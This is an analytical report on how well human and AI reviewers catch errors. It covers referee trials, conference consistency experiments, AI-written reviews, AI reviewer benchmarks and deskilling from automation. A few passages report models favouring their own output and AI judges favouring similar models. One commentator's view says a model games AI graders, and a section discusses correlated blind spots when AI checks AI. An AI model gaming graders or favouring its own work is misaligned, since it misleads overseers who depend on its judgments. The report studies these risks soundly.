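Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Nobody found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*, a review article. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports changed the number found. Some referees received the paper in the usual way and didn't know they were in a trial. They did no better or worse than the others, so the artificial setting probably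 doesn't explain the low scores.

Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial with about 600 referees for the medical journal BMJ, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), reports that referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. The error they noticed most often was a biased method of assigning people to treatments. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

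These averages may understate how many errors referees can find. As Schroter and colleagues acknowledge, a referee who has found three fatal errors has little reason to list the other six. But that can't explain why the referees who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than the rest.

A referee can also reach the right verdict after missing most of the errors. On the second paper, untrained referees found an average of only 2.13 of the nine planted errors, yet 76% recommended rejection, which was appropriate for such a bad paper. The right verdict is harder to reach when a paper has a single serious error. If referees notice that error only as often as they noticed the average planted one, about seven in ten will miss it.

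### What training changed

After the first paper, one group of referees attended a one-day workshop and another received a self-study package. A third group had no training.

| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

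Training helped referees find more errors in the second paper, but even the best group missed about two thirds of them. By the third paper, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how well each group had done at the start. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve referees' ability to detect errors.

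Choosing a different kind of referee may help more than a day of training, which is very little compared with the years it takes to become a statistician. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* describes a randomised trial in which adding an expert on research methods improved the final papers. The trial measured the quality of the papers, not the number of errors found, but it suggests that one suitable specialist can add more to a journal's ability to check papers than another generalist can.

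### Two committees for the same paper

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the conference's reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 170 of the 1,678 submissions to both (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees didn't know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

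| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not |
|---|---|---|
| **First committee accepted** | 99 | 107 |
| **First committee did not** | 96 | 580 |

*The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.*

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Each had accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had chosen by lottery, they would have disagreed on 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and both would have accepted about 46 of the same papers instead of 99. They did much better than chance, but each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. They agreed even less about the best papers. One committee picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

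Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that NeurIPS decisions had become more arbitrary since 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold and the conference had recruited thousands of new reviewers. Many researchers had believed that this growth was making decisions more arbitrary. The finding gives some support to the view that better organisation can keep up with demand, but committees that decide consistently may still be missing the same errors.

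### Missed errors and differences over merit

A mistake in a proof is there whether or not a referee notices it, so a second referee may catch what the first missed. Deciding whether a correct but modest theorem belongs at a conference is partly a matter of preference, and a second referee only adds another preference. Averaging more opinions would make such decisions more repeatable but not necessarily better.

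Unlike the planted-error trials, which measured missed errors, the NeurIPS experiments mostly measured differences of opinion about merit. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the 203 papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions, and received answers about 99. In 48% of the responses, the chair considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

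In some cases, though, one committee had found a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee recommended unless it had a fatal flaw, and it rejected four of the 203 because of such flaws. The committees disagreed about whether two more papers had fatal flaws. These figures are small, but they leave out lesser errors and every error that both committees missed.

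### How many reviews AI writes

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers for ICLR's 2024 conference used language models to help write their reviews. The estimate comes from *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang and colleagues, 2024), which compared how often certain words appeared in the reviews with how often they appear in text known to come from people or from AI. This method estimates the share of all the text that AI substantially changed, so it can't identify individual reviews or count how many reviewers used AI.

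In November 2025 the company Pangram ran its AI detector, a model trained to tell human writing from AI writing, on all 75,800 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference and classified 21% of them as fully AI-generated. An independent evaluation in 2025 found that the detector wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in 1,000. At that rate, at most about 76 of the nearly 16,000 reviews it flagged would be human-written. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that AI use exactly doubled, but it had clearly become common.

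A detector can estimate whether a person or an AI wrote the words of a review, but not which of them judged the paper. One referee might spend a day checking a proof and then have AI turn the notes into sentences, while another might upload the paper and paste the AI's reply into the review form. Some referees were also cutting corners without AI. *AI in Peer Review*, by Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, mentions the publisher IOP's search of about 500,000 reviews, which found that nearly 2,500 (0.5%) shared at least 60% of their text with another review.

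### AI feedback for ICLR's referees

Thakkar and colleagues used AI to help referees improve reviews they had already written. For the 2025 ICLR conference, they randomly divided about 11,500 papers into three groups in which all, half or none of the reviews qualified for feedback. An hour after a referee submitted a qualifying review, a system built from five language models could reply with suggestions. It looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The referee could ignore the suggestions, and nobody on the committee except the programme chairs could see them. Each review took about a minute to process and cost about 50 cents.

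Of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, referees revised 26.6%, compared with 9.4% in the control group. One referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After receiving feedback that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, the referee asked about Llama 3 instead. Two researchers compared 100 reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these reviews from referees who had adopted most of the suggestions.

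The system was not designed to add new criticisms. It also rarely challenged a referee's misunderstanding, because it could do so only when it was certain and could quote the passage that proved the referee wrong. The trial therefore shows that AI can help referees express their criticisms more clearly, but doesn't show that it helps them find more errors. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. Authors' replies to referees in the feedback group were 6% longer, which could mean a better discussion but also gives area chairs more to read.

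### Submissions and reviews at Organization Science

The fullest account from a single journal comes from editors at *Organization Science*, a management journal. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used Pangram to check for AI writing in the abstracts of 6,957 submissions and in 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25, and papers with some AI writing accounted for nearly all of the increase.

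| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT's release | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors made these decisions without seeing the scores, and they judged the papers that relied most on AI to be weaker. That doesn't prove that AI made the papers worse, because the link between AI use and rejection was no longer statistically significant when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author. Authors whose papers were more likely to be rejected anyway may use AI more.

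By early 2026, more than 30% of the journal's reviews also showed some use of AI. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper and allowed for each referee's usual habits. Reviews with more AI writing were much harder to read, according to a standard formula. They also used more words about theory and fewer about data, which is worrying because the errors planted in the medical trials were in the methods. But word counts are a poor measure of how many errors a review catches, and nobody checked whether the AI-written reviews missed more.

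AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on whether editors rejected a paper. The estimate is imprecise and is compatible with a rejection rate anywhere from about 9 percentage points lower to about 15 points higher. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors are probably ignoring these reviews and relying on the other referees or on their own reading. If so, such a review adds to the journal's count of completed reviews but not to its capacity to check papers, and the editor has to do the checking that the review didn't. The journal has increased its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60.

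### What another referee adds

Some major errors are much easier to notice than others, and extra referees tend to find the easy ones again. If all were equally easy to notice, adding a few referees could raise the share found from 29% to nearly all. Suppose a paper has nine major errors, and each referee has a 60% chance of noticing each of three easy ones and a 13% chance of noticing each of the six hard ones. One referee then finds 2.6 on average, about as many as in the BMJ trial.

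| Referees | Errors found if all nine are equally easy to notice | Errors found if three are easy and six are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

In the more realistic case, six referees find only 1.5 more errors than three do, and still miss between two and three of the hard ones. The true numbers could be worse, because the table assumes that referees' oversights are otherwise independent, while people with the same training may miss the same errors.

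If a program reliably caught the three easy errors, one referee and the program would together find 3.8 errors, nearly as many as two referees without it. Three referees and the program would find 5.0, barely more than the 4.9 they would find without it. For a journal that already uses three referees, the benefit depends on how they use the time they save. If they used it to raise each referee's chance of noticing each hard error from 13% to 25%, the total would rise to 6.5, about as many as six referees find without the program. But they might search less carefully once the obvious errors were gone, as people tend to do when targets are rare.

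Having a program run a routine check also looks more promising than reminding a referee to do it. Cochrane found that emails asking referees to check papers against a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely the papers reported their research.

Referees in these trials missed most of the errors, so a journal could get three reports on every paper and still publish many serious mistakes. We therefore can't measure the shortage of experts just by counting the reviews needed for each valid result, because we would be assuming that a reviewer who approves a paper is right. It is uncertain how far this applies outside medicine. A referee who works through a mathematical proof line by line may catch more than one who reads a clinical paper in an evening, although human readers did miss the mistake that OSVerify found in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture.

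### Importance and deterrence

Besides finding errors, referees judge whether a result is new, whether it matters and whether the paper deserves readers' time. The planted-error trials tested almost none of this, since they used papers that journals had already accepted. Machines could take over much of the search for errors, and referees would still have to make these judgments. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that expert judgments of merit are informative, because the committees agreed on twice as many acceptances as they would have by lottery. They also suggest that a single committee's verdict is an unreliable guide to which papers are best.

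Review may also prevent errors that referees never see. Suppose authors would leave ten errors in a paper that nobody would review, but correct six of them because they expect referees to read it. At the BMJ rate, a referee would then find about one of the remaining four. A planted-error trial would count the error the referee found but not the six the authors corrected, because the researchers insert their errors after the authors have finished checking.

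This deterrent can work even if referees miss some errors. An author who has spent a year on a paper has good reason to check it again if there is even a 30% chance that a referee will find an embarrassing mistake. Someone who can generate another paper in a day has much less to lose. Editors at *Organization Science* rejected nearly 70% of the most heavily AI-written submissions without sending them to referees, but the number of such submissions kept growing.

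## How AI judgments compare with those of experts

Human referees miss most planted errors and often disagree about merit, so an AI reviewer might not have to be very good to match them. To find out how close AI has come, researchers have had models make decisions that experts had already made and counted how often the models and experts agreed.

### Predicting Mathlib's decisions

In May 2026 Xie and colleagues released MathlibPR, a test built from Mathlib's pull request history. It contains 15,895 versions of proposed changes, all of which had passed the automated build. Maintainers accepted 11,409 of these versions. Of the other 4,486, contributors revised 3,687 before acceptance, and 799 came from requests that maintainers never accepted. AI systems had to label each version as ready to merge, not ready, or uncertain.

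The systems received evidence in three stages. The first supplied the changed code, the files around it and a summary of Mathlib's rules on naming, style and documentation. The second added the results of automated checks, and the third added the contributor's title and description. Xie and colleagues withheld reviewers' comments, which would have revealed the answer. Coding agents could also search a copy of the library, for example to see whether it already contained a theorem, but they couldn't go online.

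The most dependable system was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4. At each stage it judged 500 accepted versions and 500 that were not ready.

| Evidence supplied | Accepted versions recognised | Not-ready versions recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and written rules | 91.6% | 14.6% | 53.1% |
| Automated checks added | 91.4% | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Title and description added | 92.0% | 12.0% | 52.0% |

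Codex's average of 52% is barely better than the 50% a reviewer would score by approving everything, which would recognise all the accepted versions and none of the others. A reviewer who approved 92% at random would also average 50%, recognising 92% of the accepted versions and 8% of the others. At the last stage, Codex approved 460 of the 500 accepted versions, but also about 415 of the 500 that were not ready.

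Codex's rejections were rare but more informative. It rejected about 83 of the 1,000 versions, and 60 of those were not ready. Using it as a filter would still save maintainers very little work. If half of all incoming changes were ready and maintainers read everything Codex didn't reject, they would do about 1.9 reviews for each ready change instead of 2.

Codex also scored each version, and it ranked an accepted version above a not-ready one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stricter threshold would therefore have caught more of the not-ready versions but also rejected more good ones. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recognised 12% of not-ready versions at the last stage, but it failed to return a usable answer in 44% of cases, often because it ran out of time.

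### What "later revised" means

A contributor may revise the first version that compiles before anyone reviews it, perhaps to finish the work or choose a better name. A reviewer may ask for a change that another reviewer would not have wanted. MathlibPR labels all these early versions "not ready", although some maintainers might have accepted them.

If 40% of the versions labelled not ready were actually good enough to accept, a perfect reviewer would approve those and mark only 60% of the group as not ready. That is still five times Codex's 12%, so wrong labels probably explain only part of its low score. The true share of wrong labels is unknown because no Mathlib experts judged the same versions from the same evidence.

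Xie and colleagues examined 30 of the requests that Mathlib never accepted. Twenty had a documented technical problem, and in 15 of these the problem applied to the tested version and was visible in the evidence supplied. Some of the others may have failed because the author lost interest or no reviewer was available. Leaving out all 799 versions from unaccepted requests changed the average scores by less than one percentage point. But the audit did not cover the much larger group of revised versions, where the labels are most doubtful.

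A correct rejection can also be based on a bad reason, which doesn't help a contributor who needs to know what to fix. Xie and colleagues compared the reasons given for 12 correct rejections with human reviewers' comments. Codex identified the reviewers' concern in two of its three cases and part of it in the third. Claude Code identified part of the concern in all three of its cases. Two smaller open models gave irrelevant or unsupported reasons for the other six rejections.

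The test also handicapped Codex by setting its reasoning effort to "none", so it answered without extended reasoning. Both agents' models are now several releases old. The 12% is therefore a weak guide to how a current system would do with extended reasoning.

### Choosing between research proposals

Mathlib's reviewers apply the conventions of one library. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a broader kind of judgment, whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

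At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another that answered the same question, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences that the first researcher held with strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the resulting labels. Another researcher had scored both proposals in 50 of the pairs, and agreement on those was 83%.

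Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the models, matching 60% of the labels, and the lowest matched about 41%. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so most of the models did no better than guessing could. Baig and colleagues found it difficult to rank the models with so few pairs.

Part of the gap arose because the models did not follow the scoring guide. Researchers and models both had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs, or about three pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities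 by up to 25 points. Developers may be able to correct such biases without improving the models' understanding of research.

The comparison also favoured the researchers, who could talk to each other. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have conferred. Another commenter calculated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, but none of the other models tested this way improved consistently.

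### Designing experiments and choosing questions

AI does much better at judgments that an experiment can quickly test. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

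The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts and cost roughly a thirtieth as much per attempt. Because the comparison used only eight problems, the true ratio for efficiency could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. For the leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Choosing an experiment takes judgment that no proof checker can supply, so the models' performance in TasteVal is strong evidence that judgment as such is not beyond AI. But the models received a result after each experiment and could correct their mistakes. A Mathlib maintainer who accepts an awkward definition may not discover the mistake until years later, when other people try to build on it.

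Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar division in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Once the formal checks have passed, much of the work left to referees and maintainers is deciding whether a question or theorem is worth anyone's time.

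### Models that prefer their own work

Epoch AI, a research group, tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met that standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks and preferred their own output to better human work.

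A reviewer with that preference would approve too much AI-written work and might turn away good work by people. Replacing the reviewer with another company's model may not solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models whose answers resemble their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy.

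Authors may also learn to exploit AI reviewers. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but training a model on AI graders' verdicts would naturally have this effect. An AI reviewer's approval would then be least reliable for work by models that had the most training of this kind.

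### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

An obvious precaution is to add a second AI reviewer. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If they miss exactly the same faults, both miss 10% and the second reviewer adds nothing. Let *m* be the share of faults that each reviewer misses, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Then

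share of faults that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If there are 1,000 faults and each reviewer misses 100, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between misses | Faults the second reviewer adds to those caught | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

AI reviewers are likely to share blind spots because developers train them on much of the same text, often with similar methods. An error is especially likely to survive if the reviewers miss it for the same reason the author made it. For example, if several textbooks repeat a false lemma, a model may rely on it in a proof and the AI reviewers may accept it.

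Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI is tempting but creates false confidence as correlated blind spots spread. By the table's figures, a team that assumes its reviewers' misses are unrelated expects 10 faults in 1,000 to get through, but 55 would get through if the misses had a correlation of 0.5. Measuring how often the reviewers agree would not reveal this, because reviewers with the same blind spots agree more often.

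The warning is a theoretical argument, but older models provide some evidence for it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked among the three wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Part of the difference is because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

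The draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture shows more directly than matching wrong answers in an exam how AI reviews can miss the same fault. Twelve rounds of AI review missed a mistake in the draft that OSVerify later found. If each round had an independent, even chance of finding it, all 12 would miss it only about once in 4,000 cases. The mistake may have been hard to find, but in that case repeating the review was a poor way to look for it.

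A team can measure how correlated its reviewers' misses are by planting faults. Suppose it plants 200 and each of two AI reviewers misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, they should both miss about two of the same faults. If they both miss the same 12, the correlation is about 0.56, and the second reviewer catches 8 of the first one's 20 misses instead of about 18.

Checks that work differently, such as running a program on real data, are more likely to catch what an AI reviewer misses. A human reviewer may also help, but people tend to miss some of the same things machines do. For example, Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that Anthropic's automatic check had missed.

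### Newer models and fallible experts

Defenders of AI review can reasonably argue that newer models will soon do better than those in MathlibPR, which tested older models under poor conditions. The argument is less convincing for TASTE, where Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests. But TASTE, with 92 pairs, is too small to detect a modest improvement, such as a rise from 60% to 65%.

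The contrast with TasteVal may come from the way companies improve models. Companies can generate as many problems with measurable outcomes as they want and train models on them, but preferences between proposals have to come from a few busy experts. The TASTE developer who replied to commenters expects models to get much better at research with measurable results, but is unsure how far that skill will carry over to research without measurable results. If it carries over well, AI could quickly reach expert level at the remaining judgments; otherwise, progress will depend on collecting expert opinions, which takes up the time that AI review is meant to save.

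Another reply is that experts disagree with each other, so nobody should expect an AI reviewer to match them perfectly. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and classified why they disagreed.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave | 23% |
| Different weight given to importance, novelty and feasibility | 21% |
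| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

AI could plausibly read a proposal more accurately than a hurried person and know the earlier work better. Many disagreements about how a technique would behave could be settled by trying it. But where researchers value different things, there may be no correct answer for a model to match. If two experts would agree on such a choice only slightly more often than chance, an editor would lose little by leaving it to an AI system.

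The loss could be larger if every editor did the same. Suppose five journals each have a 50% chance of rejecting an unusual but valuable paper. If their editors decide independently, the chance that all five reject it is about 3%. If all five rely on one model that gives the same verdict each time, the chance is 50%. Disagreement among experts is unfair to individual authors, but it gives unpopular ideas several chances. Journals could preserve some of that variety by using different AI reviewers, provided their judgments differ.

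### A trial that could justify replacing experts

High agreement with experts would not be enough to justify replacing them with AI, because the measure counts every disagreement as the AI's error, even when the expert is wrong. A better test would also track what happens to the work after approval.

Mathlib, for example, could test an AI reviewer on new pull requests that no model has seen in training. Two maintainers would judge each one separately, using the same evidence as the AI reviewer. The AI reviewer should agree with each maintainer about as often as the maintainers agree with each other. When it disagrees with one of them, a third maintainer who doesn't know which verdict is the AI's should side with it about half the time. Its reasons should also identify the problems that contributors need to fix.

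If the AI reviewer passed, Mathlib could randomly assign each later request to either the AI reviewer or maintainers for a decision. After a year or more, people who didn't know which group a change belonged to would count how many approved changes someone had to undo or substantially rewrite. If that rate is 5% for maintainers and the AI reviewer is equally good, about 830 approved changes in each group would give an 80% chance of ruling out an AI reviewer rate more than three percentage points higher. Maintainers would also have to read a sample of the AI reviewer's rejections, since a reviewer can avoid bad approvals by rejecting good work.

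Passing this trial would be good evidence that the AI reviewer could replace maintainers for the kinds of changes in the trial. It would be weaker evidence for a new area of mathematics, or for changes by a newer AI author whose mistakes the reviewer might share. Mathlib's maintainers would therefore need to keep judging a random sample of the AI reviewer's decisions, and to repeat the trial if their judgments began to diverge from the reviewer's.

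## Whether expertise lasts when machines do the routine checking

Comparing AI reviewers with maintainers is useful only while the maintainers' judgment stays good, and people build that judgment partly through the routine work that machines now take over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can, then leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But an operator who only watches gets out of practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while someone out of practice overshoots in both directions and can't easily tell whether the plant or their last adjustment is at fault. Taking over after a failure also requires more skill than usual.

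The first people to supervise automated plants had gained their skills by running plants by hand. Bainbridge warned that later supervisors would not have those skills, and concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

Code reviewers and referees usually have hours to respond rather than seconds. They also keep practising some of the skills they need. A Mathlib maintainer who never checks a proof by hand, for example, still judges definitions every week. Automating routine checks therefore threatens the judgment still left to people only if they need the routine work to develop it. That is plausible in mathematics, where people learn that a definition is awkward by trying to prove things with it.

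### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan turn this concern into a mathematical model. An organisation's skill at detecting a given kind of error fades, and practice and training renew it:

skill next period = share that survives × skill now + new practice and training

In their main illustration 85% survives, so the organisation has to replace 15% of its skill each period to stay level.

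Gan and Gan measure evidence about errors on a scale where independent sources add up. The total is what anyone would notice, plus what trained people notice, plus what the automated checker finds. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound work, then

share of errors detected = Φ(√total evidence − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Once the total is large, extra evidence hardly raises detection. Suppose untrained people would contribute 0.25 and the staff's skill adds 2.46. One more unit of skill would catch about 67 more errors in every 1,000 alongside a checker that contributes 2.25, but only about one more alongside a checker that contributes 16. Training costs the same in both cases, so an organisation with the better checker has less reason to pay for it.

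| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 16 |
| Skill the organisation chooses to keep | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors detected ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures don't predict how any real organisation would perform. But the organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors, so neither carelessness nor shifting harm onto others explains the result. With the stronger checker, the organisation misses fewer errors over the long run (8.8% instead of 15.0%) but more during failures (41.3% instead of 23.0%).

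An organisation that can't tolerate such a bad spell could set a minimum level of skill. Keeping enough skill to detect half of all errors whenever the checker fails would raise its costs by about 15%. It could also flag more work during a failure. Accepting false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5% would raise initial detection from 21.5% to 50.6%, but someone would have to deal with the extra alarms.

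The reserve matters less where decisions can wait. Mathematicians who learn of a kernel bug can wait for the developers to fix it, but a team with a security hole may have to change its code that day. The model also depends on people recognising the failure. If an AI reviewer stops catching a new AI author's errors and no one notices, no one will start rebuilding their skills.

### Getting through the time it takes to retrain

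Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from training until four periods after it begins. If they begin training when the checker fails, they must rely on their existing skill for that period and the next three. If their skill starts at 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To stay at or above 1, it must start at 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372, which falls to 1.235, 1.111 and finally 1.

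If training took eight periods to help, experts would have to start at 1 ÷ 0.9⁷, or about 2.09. Skills that take years to learn therefore need a much larger reserve. Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. If it adds 0.1 each period, it exactly replaces the loss, and a starting level of 1 is enough. Checking by hand during the failure may also help, since it is practice.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

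In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging nearly 28 years in practice.

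In this observational study, the researchers did not randomly choose which doctors would start using AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the fall in the detection rate. For example, if 40% of the earlier patients had adenomas and doctors found them in 71% of those patients, the rate would be 28.4%. If only 31.5% of the later patients had adenomas and doctors still found them in 71% of those patients, the rate would be 22.4%. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

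Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Even on days with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Since AI raised detection in most randomised trials, a change in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall in detection. Doctors may also have looked less carefully without losing any skill.

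Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
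|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. But the estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. That would make lasting harm less of a concern, but in Gan and Gan's model most of the damage comes soon after the checker fails. An average over the Norwegians' whole final phase could hide worse performance at its start.

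*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The medical evidence is therefore cause for concern, but it isn't enough to reliably estimate the size of the effect.

### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different automatic systems turned off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the aids off. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, and only one got through an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. In another test, the researchers secretly disabled the failure warnings and gave the pilots a faulty altimeter. All 16 remarked that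 something was wrong, but 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

Diagnosing a problem without an alarm is closer to expert review than steering is. But Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they began using automation, so the results don't show how much skill the pilots had lost. A 1971 experiment they describe provides some of the missing evidence. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but they got significantly worse at the mental side of flying, which includes recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

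### Learning to program with AI

The evidence on people who are still learning comes from a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

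Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write everything finished in about 20 minutes and scored 39%, while those who had it write code and then made sure they understood the result took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Each of these groups had only a few people, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have chosen better.

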